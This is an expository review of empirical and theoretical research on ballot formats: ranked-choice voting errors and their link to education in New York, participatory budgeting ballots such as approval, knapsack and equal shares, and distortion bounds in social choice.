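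Ranking may not cause all of that gap. The ranked race on a ballot is often a crowded contest for mayor or governor, while some of the unranked races have only one or two candidates. Comparing the same office before and after a change of system avoids this problem, but other conditions can change between elections. Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, collected several such comparisons. In Maine's second congressional district, the share of ballots without a valid vote for the House fell from 3.5% in 2016 to 2.1% in 2018, when voters first ranked candidates. But 2016 was a presidential year, when many people vote for president and leave the rest blank. In Scotland's council elections, the share of rejected ballots rose from 0.8% to 1.8% in 2007, but the country adopted multi-seat districts at the same time. Little changed in Minneapolis.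 An increase of three in a thousand would be easy to miss where the totals include blank votes.

Parry and Kidd argue that any losses should be weighed against the votes that affect the outcome only because of ranking. In a single-choice election, someone who supports a minor candidate has no say between the top two, whereas a ranking lets her vote move to one of them. They cite research in which ranking increased the number of votes that affected the outcome between the top candidates by an average of 17%. Pettigrew points out that most ranked races end in the first round, when no votes move. Even if the 17% applied to only one race in ten, the average gain would be 1.7%, several times the loss from first-round mistakes, although the voters who gain are not the ones who lose.

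### Who loses their vote?

*More Choices, More Problems?* (Cormack, 2023) examined New York's first ranked mayoral primary, in 2021, across the city's 65 state assembly districts. On average, 1.2% of the ballots in a district had an overvote that could void them, ranging from 0.4% to 4.1%. The rate was lower in districts where more adults had a college degree (a correlation of −0.73) and where incomes were higher (−0.67). The link with education also held within the Bronx, Brooklyn, Queens and Manhattan, so differences between rich and poor boroughs don't fully explain it.

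Cormack's model predicts overvotes on 1.5% of ballots in a district at the 25th percentile for education, where 15.8% of adults have a degree, and on 0.9% in a district at the 75th percentile, where 25% do. Districts with more Black or Hispanic residents also had more overvotes, but the share of white residents had no separate effect once she accounted for education and income. Education and income are so closely correlated (0.85) that it is hard to tell from 65 districts which of the two matters. The figures are also for whole districts of about 130,000 residents, so they can't show which residents made the mistakes.

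Cormack found no such link with education in the 2017 primary or the 2013 general election, when voters marked a single name. She concluded that ranking had disadvantaged less educated and poorer areas. Parry and Kidd object that her main hypothesis failed, since discarded ballots had not become more common overall, and that she should have stopped there. That objection is weak because the average can stay the same while mistakes shift from some districts to others, and a correlation of −0.73 across 65 districts would almost never arise by chance. Their objection to her choice of elections is stronger. Over a dozen candidates ran in 2021, whereas the winner took more than 70% of the vote in both earlier contests.

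A bigger problem is that Cormack's records identify overvotes only for 2021. For the earlier years, they give only a total of "unrecorded" votes, without reasons. That total averaged 1.8% in 2017, over 30 times the rejection rate that Pettigrew and Radley's comparison implies for unranked races. Cormack believes that the total excludes blank votes, but a figure that high probably includes many votes that weren't overvotes. If so, we can't tell from the earlier elections whether overvoting was already more common in less educated districts.

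The evidence for the gap within 2021 is much stronger. Pettigrew and Radley likewise found more mismarked ballots in areas with more racial minorities, lower incomes and less education. Older research that Maloy and Ward review found more uncounted votes in less educated precincts under single-choice voting too, so ranking may have widened an existing gap rather than created one. If overvotes become ten times as common everywhere, a gap of 0.06 percentage points between two districts grows to 0.6 points, even though the ratio of their overvote rates stays the same.

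Cormack's follow-up on the 2025 primary, *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026), found that voided ballots had become much less common across the city. Less educated districts still had more of them, but the link with education was weaker than in 2021. Voter learning could explain both changes, but two New York primaries aren't enough to separate it from other changes, such as a different set of candidates. Overvotes in San Francisco also became less common over its first three years of ranked elections, although later research still found more of them in precincts with more Black residents.

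Pettigrew and Radley were sceptical that voters learn to make fewer errors with experience, because Alaska had lower error rates in its first two ranked elections than San Francisco had after more than a decade of them. Parry and Kidd reply that Alaskans and San Franciscans differ in many other ways. Comparing New York with itself over time is more informative, even with only two elections.

Some mistakes can be prevented without giving up rankings. New York's polling-place scanners warn voters about an error and let them ask for a new ballot, and Cormack found a smaller share of overvotes among people who voted in person than among those who voted by mail. The two groups may differ in other ways, however, and the city also gives mail voters some time to correct errors. Better explanations may help as well. New America's *The Voting Experience* reports that 61% of voters in ranked-choice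 cities found the instructions very easy to understand, compared with 73% in single-choice cities. The Center for Civic Design's *What we've learned about designing for new voting methods* reports that people shown an unfamiliar ballot preferred more information to minimal instructions, though that doesn't prove they would make fewer mistakes with it. In the campaign emails that Cormack collected, New York candidates asked people to rank them first but never explained how the ranking worked.

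### The same candidates on three ballots

In a real election, everyone in a race uses the same kind of ballot, so researchers can't see how the same people would have managed with another. Maloy and Ward avoided this problem with an online experiment just before the presidential primaries of March 2020. They randomly assigned over 6,000 adults in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia to fill in a presidential ballot by marking a single candidate, ranking the candidates, or grading them from A to F. Each ballot listed either six or eight real politicians, and the software did not prevent any mistakes.

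Maloy and Ward distinguished mismarked ballots, which broke at least one instruction, from void ballots, which contributed nothing to the count. Any mistake voided a single-mark ballot, but a ranked ballot was void only if the voter gave the highest ranking they used to more than one candidate.

Ranking multiplied the odds of at least one mistake by about 2.4, and grading multiplied them by 1.4. Neither made a void ballot more likely. For ranking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% lower odds of a void ballot to 14% higher odds, so the small drop in void ballots could easily be due to chance. The title of FairVote's article about the experiment, *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows* (Bartola), goes well beyond these results.

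The experiment doesn't contradict Pettigrew and Radley either. The standard errors Maloy and Ward report imply that roughly 6% of the single-mark ballots were void, over a hundred times the rejection rate in real unranked races. Some participants were probably clicking through a paid survey carelessly, and nothing warned them of mistakes. With that many void ballots in every group, nobody could detect an extra three per thousand.

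It also doesn't resolve the dispute about unequal error rates. In the comparison between ranked and single-mark ballots, more educated participants were not significantly less likely to make mistakes. But that analysis estimates a single effect of education across both ballots, so it doesn't show whether ranking widens the gap between more and less educated voters. Age had a clearer effect, with older people making fewer mistakes. Older voters in other surveys have reported more trouble understanding ranked-choice voting, so people's reported understanding of a ballot may be a poor predictor of how accurately they fill it in.

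### Do people find out more before they rank?

A voter can fill in a ranked ballot correctly and still know nothing about most of the candidates. In a single-choice race, she can vote for her party's candidate without learning about the others. To rank four candidates, she also has to compare the other three, and her party affiliation gives her little help in choosing between two independents. Ntounias, in *Voter Information Search and Ranked Choice Voting*, predicted that people who expected to rank candidates would therefore read more, especially about those outside their own party.

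In one study, 1,488 Americans were told that they would vote in a statewide election, some by ranking the candidates and others by choosing one. Before answering questions about the four candidates and voting, they could open a profile of each, with a short biography, policy positions and endorsements. Those who expected to rank didn't open more profiles, spend longer reading or answer more questions correctly than those who expected to choose one. The median participant looked at two of the four profiles.

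Participants scored slightly worse on the factual questions than they would have by guessing, so they may not have been paying attention. Ntounias argues that they were, because few abstained and their answers followed clear patterns by age, education and party. He also repeated the experiment with 1,186 registered voters and paid them a bonus for correct answers. Ranking still made no difference, but these participants didn't answer any more accurately. The results are good evidence that the word "rank" doesn't by itself make people read more, but weaker evidence about a real campaign, in which candidates may ask their rivals' supporters for a second choice and voters have months to hear about them.

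If people don't learn more, the lower places in a ranking may be mostly noise. The typical participant had looked at only two candidates and had little more than labels and first impressions for judging the other two. *Sincere, Strategic, or Something Else?*, a survey experiment, found that ranking seemed to make people less certain how to decide whom to support.

### Five rankings or all of them?

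One response is to limit the number of rankings, as New York does. With twelve candidates, a voter who can rank all of them faces a grid of 144 ovals. A limit of five cuts this to 60 and removes seven columns in which she could overvote. She also doesn't have to rank people she has never heard of, although she can stop early anyway where short rankings are allowed.

Limiting the number of rankings can also cause mistakes. In Maloy and Ward's experiment, people could use only six rankings, even when the ballot listed eight candidates. With eight candidates, ranked ballots were 11 percentage points more likely than single-mark ballots to contain a mistake. Maloy and Ward suspect that some people put several candidates in sixth place to show disapproval of them all.

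The main drawback of a limit is that more ballots run out of choices, or become "exhausted", though this also happens without a limit when people rank only a few candidates. According to The Context's *Does ranked choice voting affect how many ballots are counted*, a 2015 study by Burnett and Kogan found that between 9.6% and 27.1% of ballots were exhausted in four local elections. That is far more than the 0.53% that Pettigrew and Radley found were rejected because of mistakes. But an exhausted ballot still counts in the earlier rounds, and a vote for the same losing favourite in a single-choice election would have given the voter no more say between the finalists. *Minority Electorates and Ranked Choice Voting*, another paper on Ballotpedia's list, found substantially higher exhaustion rates in New York in 2021 and Alaska in 2022 where many voters belonged to ethnic and racial minorities.

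Dickerson, Martin and McCune point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* that the limit can even determine who wins when preferences are fixed. Suppose 100 people vote as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ann | None | None |
| 35 | Ben | None | None |
| 13 | Cara | Dan | Ben |
| 12 | Dan | Cara | Ben |

Dan goes out first and his 12 votes move to Cara, who then has 25 and goes out next. With three rankings, all 25 votes move to Ben, who beats Ann by 60 to 40. With only two, those 25 ballots are exhausted and Ann wins by 40 to 35. Officials would declare her the majority winner because she has 53% of the remaining votes, although 60 of the 100 voters preferred Ben to her.

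Cara's and Dan's supporters could have avoided this by ranking Ben second, but only if they had guessed who would reach the final round. A tight limit brings back some of the tactical guesswork that ranking is supposed to remove. The problem should be less common with five rankings, because a voter would have to leave both finalists out of all five choices. It is most likely in a race with many minor candidates. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) recommends letting voters rank everyone, to keep more ballots in the final round and make a true majority more likely.

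Election officials can calculate the largest number of ballots that a limit on rankings could have exhausted early. If a voter used only two of her five rankings and her ballot ran out, the limit was not the cause. Only exhausted ballots with every ranking filled in could have stayed in the count longer. If there are fewer of those than the winner's margin in the final round, allowing more rankings could not have reversed the result between the two finalists.

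## Which ballots work best in participatory budgeting?

Residents usually propose the projects on a participatory budgeting ballot, and officials estimate the cost of each workable idea. After the vote, a counting rule uses the ballots to select a set of projects the city can afford. Hundreds of cities ask voters to make much the same decision, but their ballots differ widely. Yang and colleagues report that voters can approve up to ten projects in Lyon, assign five points in Gdańsk and rank three projects in Kraków. In São Paulo, residents can rank up to five proposals in each district, according to *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025).

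That variety makes participatory budgeting the best place to test ballot formats, and much of the evidence is public. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points to two large sources of ballots: Pabulib, an open library with data from hundreds of votes, and the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform, which many American cities use to run their votes. Comparing one city with another is risky, though, because cities differ in much more than their ballots. In two of the main studies, researchers therefore gave different ballots to paid online workers who faced the same choice.

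### Ten items for a desert island

In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods* (2018), Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues asked over 1,200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to imagine being stranded on a desert island. The workers could take items weighing up to 65 pounds in total, with weight standing in for cost. The researchers avoided city projects because the value of a better park, for example, depends on the parks each person already has nearby.

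| Item | Weight | Average value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 29.3 |
| Pocket knife | 5 | 14.8 |
| Compass | 5 | 9.4 |
| Map | 8 | 9.5 |
| First aid kit | 10 | 14.9 |
| Mirror | 10 | 5.8 |
| Raincoat | 10 | 5.4 |
| Top coat | 20 | 2.3 |
| Sunglasses | 25 | 1.9 |
| Pistol | 30 | 6.7 |

In the first part, 720 people each used one format. Five groups of 120 each used a different ballot, and each person in a sixth group divided 100 points among the items. Benadè and colleagues treated these points as the true value of the items. To test a ballot, they repeatedly drew 60 votes at random, used them to choose a set of items, and added up the points that 60 people from the sixth group had given that set. The welfare loss is the percentage by which this total fell short of the best possible set's total.

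Another 500 people both filled in a ballot and divided points. Half did the ballot first, and half divided the points first. This showed how often people's votes matched the points they gave.

| Format | Average time to vote | Welfare loss | Votes that matched the person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-approval | 45 seconds | Under 0.5% | Over half |
| Threshold approval | Between 45 and 96 seconds | Between 0.5% and 8% | Over a third |
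| Knapsack | About 70 seconds | Between 0.5% and 8% | Over a third |
| Ranking by value | About 70 seconds | 8% | Few |
| Ranking by value for money | Almost 3 minutes | Under 0.5% | Few |
| Dividing 100 points | 96 seconds | (Benchmark) | (Benchmark) |

Benadè and colleagues called approval the clearest winner, but the voters felt otherwise. They thought that ranking by value captured their preferences best, by a clear margin, and that the two approval ballots captured them worst. They found ranking by value for money harder than anything else. (The paper's introduction says that voters generally favoured ranking by value for money, but its results show that they favoured ranking by value.)

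### Was the shortest ballot really the best?

The consistency test favours short ballots. A vote passed only if it matched the person's points exactly, apart from ties. With 5-approval, a voter passes if she separates her top five items from the rest, which mostly means telling her fifth favourite from her sixth. With a full ranking, she has to get all nine neighbouring pairs right. If she has a 90% chance with each pair, she passes about 90% of the time with approval and 39% with a ranking, even though she is equally careful with both.

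Benadè and colleagues doubted that ranking ballots scored low because there are so many possible rankings, since knapsack ballots did well even though voters could also choose from many sets. But ten items allow at most 1,024 sets, compared with about 3.6 million rankings.

The choice was also unusually easy. Judging by the average points, the best set is the seven lightest items, which weigh 51 pounds and are worth 89.1 points. Even a voter who ignored value and ranked the items from lightest to heaviest would have put these seven at the top, and nothing else would have fitted. This probably explains why value-for-money rankings led to almost the best set even though they rarely matched people's points, a result that Benadè and colleagues found mysterious.

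The five most valued items alone are worth 77.9 points, or 87% of the maximum, and use less than half of the weight limit. Asking voters to tick five items works very well in that situation. It might reveal much less in a city with fifty projects instead of ten, where one neighbourhood wants a bus lane and another wants a playground. Benadè and colleagues acknowledge that ten items is a small number and that their voters were probably too alike.

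The 8% loss for rankings must come from the counting rule, from mistakes in the top five places, or from both, rather than from too little information in the rankings. The first five places of a ranking are a 5-approval vote, so if people rank as carefully as they tick approvals, counting only those places would do as well as counting approvals.

The rule chose the set with the smallest worst-case loss across all the patterns of values that could have produced the votes, an idea from the theory of distortion. Cities don't use this rule. Most use a greedy rule, which funds the projects with the most support in order and skips any that no longer fit the budget. Applied to the average points in the table, the greedy rule would take the five favourites and then the 30-pound pistol, leaving no room for the mirror or the raincoat. That set is worth 84.6 points, 5% less than the best one. So even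 with perfect information about values, the greedy rule would have lost about ten times as much as Benadè and colleagues measured for 5-approval.

### Projects from real cities

Fairstein and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the island study, ran a more realistic experiment with four elections built from real proposals, such as laundry machines in schools for 50,000 and a dog park for 250,000. Two elections had 10 projects and two had 20, and each had a budget of 500,000. Each of the 1,800 participants was assigned a random home on a map of the city and used one ballot format.

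Approval with a limit of k was again the fastest format, and people found it significantly easier than every other format except dividing points. Threshold approval, which has the strongest theoretical guarantees, did not stand out. Part of k-approval's speed may come from the study's design, because people using it did not see what the projects cost. Real ballots usually show costs, which give voters more to think about.

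In *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World*, a workshop version of the paper, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal include the questions from their recall check. People who had divided points among projects only had to recognise which of four projects they had given the most points. They therefore can't have done worst because exact totals are hard to remember, though some may have given two projects the same number of points.

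These participants rated k-approval the most expressive format, while the island voters had rated approval the least expressive. One likely reason is that everyone who rated the island ballots also divided 100 points, so approval voters could compare their ballot with a much richer format, which the later participants could not do.

Yang and colleagues also found that, among students in Zurich, how expressive a student considered a format strongly predicted whether they would recommend it to a city, while ease of use made almost no difference. The students found free approval the easiest format but recommended it least.

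But a format that feels more expressive doesn't necessarily change the result. Five of the six formats in Zurich, including 5-approval, gave the 24 projects very similar shares of the support. Only free approval differed, by spreading support more evenly. Differences in strength of feeling tend to cancel out if every project has a similar mix of keen and lukewarm supporters. They would matter for a ramp that a few wheelchair users need badly and most residents would never notice, but a sample of 180 students may have included few such groups.

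### The counting rule and turnout

Fairstein and colleagues counted all their ballots with both the greedy rule and the method of equal shares. Equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 100 voters have €100,000 to spend. Sixty of them want two sports fields at €50,000 each, and the other forty want a €40,000 reading room. The greedy rule funds both fields. With equal shares, each voter gets €1,000, so the sixty can pay for one field and the forty can pay for the reading room.

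For each combination of election and format, Fairstein and colleagues drew 40 voters at random and counted their votes, repeating this 200 times. Under the greedy rule, the winners usually depended on the format and on which voters were drawn. Knapsack votes were the main exception, giving fairly stable results in two of the elections. Under equal shares, nearly the same projects won with every format, and counting only a quarter to a half of the voters rarely changed the outcome.

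This kind of stability is valuable because turnout is low, at 1–3% in some Chicago votes. But Fairstein and colleagues left people out at random, whereas residents who don't vote often differ from those who do. No counting rule can recover the preferences of a neighbourhood where hardly anyone voted.

Some of the stability may also come from a bias toward cheap projects. Fairstein and colleagues counted each approval as worth 1, whatever the project cost, and expensive projects then rarely won under equal shares. If cheap projects win almost regardless of the votes, the result will be stable. Szczupska (2025) found something similar in *Cost Considerations in Participatory Budgeting*, an experiment in which 180 Warsaw residents voted on the same 50 projects by knapsack and by 10-approval. When she funded the projects with the most votes per złoty, both ballots produced the same 37 winners.

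Cheapness can't be the whole explanation, though. Yang and colleagues used a version of equal shares that gives more weight to votes for expensive projects. Changing the format changed the fate of 1.1 of their 24 projects on average, compared with 1.7 under the greedy rule. A greedy rule that favoured cheap projects was no more stable, at 1.8. (Their projects cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs, so price had less scope to decide the result than in most cities.)

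Equal shares had no practical importance when Fairstein and colleagues wrote. Since then, Świecie and Wieliczka in Poland, Aarau and Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have used it, according to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025). *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that 1,703 voters in Aarau each spread ten points over at least three projects. People might vote differently once they know the rule. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* warns that proportional rules may encourage voters to approve only their highest priorities. Fairstein and colleagues applied both rules to the same votes, so their data could not show any such change.

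A city that uses k-approval still has to choose k. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) used rankings from 31 elections to work out what the greedy rule would fund if it counted only each voter's first choice, first two choices and so on. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the budgets based on one choice and on five choices scored only 0.76. Most ways of turning the full rankings into points produced nearly identical budgets.

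### Do real voters give up?

Gelauff and Goel's main data are 124 official ballots from the Stanford platform, of which 79 used k-approval, 32 knapsack and 13 rankings. The voters were residents deciding how to spend real money, and they were not paid to finish voting.

Voters took longer to complete more complex ballots. The median voting time was 2.6 seconds longer for each extra project on the list and 4.7 seconds longer for each extra project that people could select. It was only about 5 seconds longer for every thousand extra characters of description, which most people would need more than half a minute to read properly, so voters probably skip much of the text.

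None of these features went with a higher dropout rate. The estimates suggest that ten more projects would raise dropout by one or two percentage points at most. This is good news for cities with long lists, but it doesn't prove that length does no harm. Organisers who expect impatient voters may keep their lists short, and the data don't include people who heard about a long ballot and never opened it.

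The evidence on knapsack ballots is less clear. They took longer than approval ballots, and their dropout rate was about four points higher. Gelauff and Goel warn that cities that choose knapsack may also recruit more widely and so attract people who are less committed to finishing. In a few votes, they randomly assigned people an optional second ballot after the official one, and fewer people abandoned the knapsack ballot than the ranking ballot. However, those people had just filled in an approval ballot that looked almost the same as the ranking ballot, which may have confused them.

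Szczupska's experiment allows a cleaner comparison that she doesn't discuss. Participants used both ballots in random order, and her counts imply that 19 of the 96 people who began with approval left the knapsack ballot blank. Of the 84 who began with knapsack, only one left it blank, and only one left the approval ballot blank afterwards. People seem willing to fill in a knapsack ballot when it comes first but much less willing when it is an extra task, which is fairly reassuring for a city that would use it as the only ballot.

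The knapsack ballot also seems to take only modestly longer. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel et al., 2020) reports that voters in a Boston youth vote took a median of 61 seconds to choose up to four of ten projects in 2015. The next year, when the official ballot was knapsack and again listed ten projects, online voters took 86 seconds.

### Does a budget limit make voters thrifty?

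Goel and colleagues found that the winning projects in four American votes were about 30% cheaper on average with knapsack than with k-approval. Gelauff and Goel later compared the two ballots person by person in 17 votes. In 13 of them, people chose significantly more expensive projects on average with k-approval, and in two they chose significantly cheaper ones.

The difference almost disappears for each person's most expensive choice, which cost significantly more with k-approval in five votes and significantly more with knapsack in another five. Voters seem to keep the big project they want and choose cheaper projects for the rest.

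Some of the saving from a budget limit occurs even if voters' preferences stay the same. The resident with a budget of €100,000 likes the library extension best (€80,000), then the playground (€30,000), the bike lane (€35,000), the trees (€10,000) and the bus shelter (€20,000). If she can tick two projects, she picks the library and the playground, which cost €55,000 on average. If she instead goes down her list and adds whatever still fits the budget, she picks the library and the trees, which cost €45,000 on average. Gelauff and Goel did this calculation with real rankings and found that four ticks usually gave a more expensive selection than a budget limit.

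The knapsack screen, which shows how much money is left, itself affects what people choose. In seven of eight votes, most people chose cheaper projects on that screen than their own rankings implied.

The largest example is Warsaw, which switched from knapsack to 15-approval in 2020. Szczupska compared the two votes before the change with the two after it. The figures for 2020 and 2021 cover only the district votes.

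| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Knapsack | Knapsack | 15-approval | 15-approval |
| Projects chosen per ballot | 5.9 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Average cost of a chosen project (złoty) | 142,000 | 144,000 | 210,000 | 233,000 |
| Number of winning projects | 881 | 850 | 385 | 341 |
| Average cost of a winning project (złoty) | 68,000 | 73,000 | 151,000 | 170,000 |

The difference cannot be attributed to the switch alone, because Warsaw also merged its many neighbourhood votes into district-wide ones that year, which made the lists longer and the proposals more expensive. Szczupska partly adjusted for this by measuring each project's cost as a share of the available budget and its popularity relative to the length of the list. After the switch, more expensive projects were more popular, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.36. Under knapsack, the correlations were −0.13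 and −0.02. But a larger project in a district-wide vote may also serve more people, so the merger may still explain part of the difference.

Her experiment removes that doubt because the same people voted on the same list with both ballots. The average project that voters chose cost 1.05 million złoty with knapsack and 1.40 million with 10-approval. Knapsack funded 21 projects and 10-approval funded 10 from the same budget of 10 million. Nine projects won under both ballots, so the only difference was that knapsack funded twelve smaller projects instead of one large one.

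Whether that is an improvement depends on what the residents wanted. Goel and colleagues report that knapsack results agreed better with people's choices between pairs of projects. The advantage was clear in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but could have been chance in Boston. More importantly, people were choosing which project in each pair gives the community more benefit per dollar, and that question will tend to favour the ballot that makes people think about cost.

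Voters may also spend their remaining budget on projects they don't care much about. In Warsaw, nearly half of the knapsack ballots used more than 80% of the money, and many voters told the city's evaluators that they chose one key project and then added small ones. Those additions can hurt the key project, because the greedy rule counts a vote for a small rival as much as a vote for the key project.

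After the experiment, 46% of the people who answered Szczupska's questions wanted Warsaw to use knapsack ballots and 28% wanted approval ballots, although they found knapsack ballots harder. This fits the preference for richer formats among people who have tried more than one. However, 41 of the 180 participants didn't answer, and they may well include many of those who left the knapsack ballot blank.

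### Knapsack votes on paper

A website can add up costs as people vote, but people with paper ballots have to do it themselves. Goel and colleagues spared paper voters this arithmetic in Boston in 2016 by asking them to rank their top four projects by value for money. Officials could then go down each ranking and add projects until the budget ran out. About 90% of the roughly 4,000 voters used paper, and the rankings produced the same winners as the online knapsack votes.

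Gelauff and Goel tested the idea in eight votes where people had filled in both kinds of ballot. They measured how much money a person's knapsack vote and the knapsack vote inferred from her ranking gave to the same projects. Typically, her knapsack vote matched her own ranking at least as well as it matched about 97% of all the rankings in that vote. This shows that people answered both ballots seriously, but not that the two votes were nearly identical, and the differences in cost suggest that they often weren't.

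The ballot's wording also affects which vote officials infer. If the resident with five projects ranks them by how much she likes them, officials will infer a vote for the library and the trees. If she ranks them by value for money, the library comes fourth and no longer fits in the remaining budget, so officials will infer a vote for the other four projects, which is the best knapsack vote she could cast. Gelauff and Goel mention that ballots on the platform often simplify the instruction to "preference", which is easier to understand but gives her the worse of the two votes.

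## How much does richer information improve a collective choice?

When voters only mark or rank their options, whoever counts the ballots has to pick a winner without knowing how strongly anyone feels. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much welfare this can lose. Distortion is the largest ratio of the best option's total welfare to the winner's, across all the values voters could hold given their ballots. A distortion of 3 means that the best option's total welfare is at most three times the winner's.

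Suppose 100 people choose between options A and B, and each person's values for the two add up to 1.

| Voters | Value of A to each | Value of B to each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all 100 | 26 | 74 |

Majority rule picks A, although B is worth 2.8 times as much in total, close to the worst-case ratio of 3 for two options. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that the ratio reaches 3 when the vote splits evenly and the winner's supporters hardly care which option wins.

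One more question would reveal the problem: "Is your favourite worth at least three times as much to you as the other option?" Here all of B's supporters would say yes and all of A's would say no. A yes means the voter values their favourite at 0.75 or more, and a no means they value it between 0.5 and 0.75. B must therefore be worth at least 49.5 in total and A at most 50.5, so choosing B would lose very little, if anything. Adding this question to every two-option vote would reduce the distortion from 3 to 1.67.

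The calculation depends on everyone's values adding up to the same total. Most of this research makes that assumption, so that nobody can dominate the result by claiming enormous values. But it also limits the theory to measuring how much a voter prefers one option to another. Even if a ramp would transform one resident's life and no project matters much to her neighbour, each person's values add up to 1.

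### What a ranking can guarantee

The possible loss grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose n people each mark their favourite of m options and the option with the most marks wins. The winner must be the favourite of at least n/m people, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more, because a favourite can't be worth less than the average option. The winner is therefore worth at least n/m² in total. No option can be worth more than n, so the distortion is at most m², a bound that Caragiannis and Procaccia published in 2011. For ten options this bound is 100, although the exact worst case is 51.

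In the worst case, full rankings don't do much better unless the rule involves some chance. Suppose 80 people rank ten projects, and each person's values for the projects add up to 1. Eight of the projects are each first on ten ballots. Of the other two, X is second on 40 ballots and Y is second on the other 40. If the city picks X or Y, the winner may be worth nothing to anyone, because a voter can put a worthless project second. If it picks one of the eight favourites, the winner may be worth only 1 in total, because its ten supporters may value all ten projects equally, at 0.1 each, and nobody else may want it. Suppose those ten supporters put Y second. The 40 people who put X second may value it at 0.5 each, so X would be worth 21 in total, including 1 from the ten indifferent voters.

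A lottery can avoid some of this loss. In 2015, Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed one that half the time gives every option an equal chance. The other half of the time, an option's chance of winning is proportional to its score. An option scores 1 for each voter who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third and so on. A voter's third choice can't be worth more than 1/3 to her, because her first two choices are worth at least as much and all her values add up to 1. An option's score is therefore never below its total value to all voters. A very valuable option must have a high score and so a good chance of winning, and if no option is very valuable, a random pick doesn't lose much.

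With m options, this lottery's distortion is at most √(m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)), or 5.4 for ten options. But the guarantee applies to the average over many draws, and residents may not accept a lottery that can fund an unpopular project.

The bounds also change if values have more structure. In "metric" models, voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. A rule without a lottery can then achieve a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) confirms that no such rule can do better. A ranking may therefore be enough for an election fought along a few political dimensions, but assuming this is riskier for a list of unrelated city projects.

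### Rough values instead of an exact order

Rankings record many distinctions that hardly affect welfare, such as the order of someone's 61st and 62nd choices, but omit how much she cares about her first. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues looked for ballots that convey more useful information in the same number of bits. In their main proposal, voters name their few favourite options and place each in one of several ranges of value. For each option, the rule adds up the top ends of the ranges voters gave it, and the option with the highest total wins.

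Their proofs and those above give the following figures for 100 options.

| Ballot | Bits per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One favourite | 6.6 | About 5,000 |
| One favourite, and whether it is worth at least 0.1 | 7.6 | At most 1,000 |
| Full ranking | 525 | At least 2,451, or at most 23 with a lottery |
| All 100 options, each in one of eight ranges | 300 | Under 4 |

In the last row, the lowest range covers values near zero, and each of the others spans a factor of 3.7. The estimates can therefore be too high by at most about that factor, which keeps the distortion under 4. The saving in bits disappears on short lists. With ten options and five ranges, the ballot takes 23 bits, slightly more than a ranking.

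Mandal and colleagues also proved that marking a single option is about as good as any other ballot with as few possible answers. If a ballot has fewer possible answers than there are options, and the voting rule doesn't involve chance, the distortion is unbounded.

A follow-up by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, works out how many bits each voter must send, on any ballot, to guarantee a distortion of d. If the question is fixed in advance, each voter must send roughly m/d bits. If organisers draw one question at random and put it to everybody, roughly m/d³ bits are enough. Both figures omit factors that grow slowly with m. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) still cites these results as the limits of what is possible.

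If the city tolerates more distortion, the ballots can be shorter because voters can leave out their lower choices. If the best option isn't among a voter's top ten, she values each of those ten at least as much, so her ballot still supports good alternatives. The lower limit on ballot length comes from a problem in which each voter likes a small set of options equally. One option might appear in many of those sets, or the sets might hardly overlap. If the ballots are too short, voters with different sets have to give the same answer, and the city can't tell whether there is a shared favourite, whatever counting rule it uses.

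### A ranking and a few numbers

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, asked how much a few numerical questions would add to complete rankings. Under their simplest rule, each voter reports the values of her top λ options, for any whole number λ, and the option with the highest total reported value wins. With m options, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ.

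| Values asked for, with ten options | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.8 |

In the 51–49 example, if each person states how much they value their favourite, A totals 26 and B totals 49, so the rule picks B. The bound holds even if people's values add up to different amounts, although people would then have to state their values on a common scale.

A more elaborate method uses binary search. It first finds which options are worth at least half as much to a voter as her favourite. The first question is about the middle option in her ranking, and each later question is about the middle of whichever part still contains the boundary. For 100 options, this takes about seven questions. The search is repeated for a quarter, an eighth and so on, and all the options between two consecutive boundaries are then treated as equally valuable. Asking a number of questions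 proportional to (log m)² keeps the distortion below a fixed limit, however long the list is.

That is impressive for long lists, but for ten options (log₂ 10)² is about 11, so a voter might as well state all ten values. Amanatidis and colleagues also proved that no fixed number of questions per voter can keep the distortion below a constant as the list grows.

Researchers have since applied the idea to other decisions. *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (2025) focuses on the voter whom a committee represents worst. It finds that rankings and 2k² numerical questions, or 50 questions for a committee of five, are enough to choose k members with a distortion of 3. In stable matching, where the members of two groups rank each other and form pairs, one question per person brings the distortion down to 2. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026)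 finds that it is hard to do better even with more questions. The first few numerical answers seem to provide most of the benefit.

### Threshold approval

A threshold approval ballot shows something about how strongly voters prefer projects without requiring them to give numbers. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues suggest asking voters to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and then to select every project that would receive at least 100.

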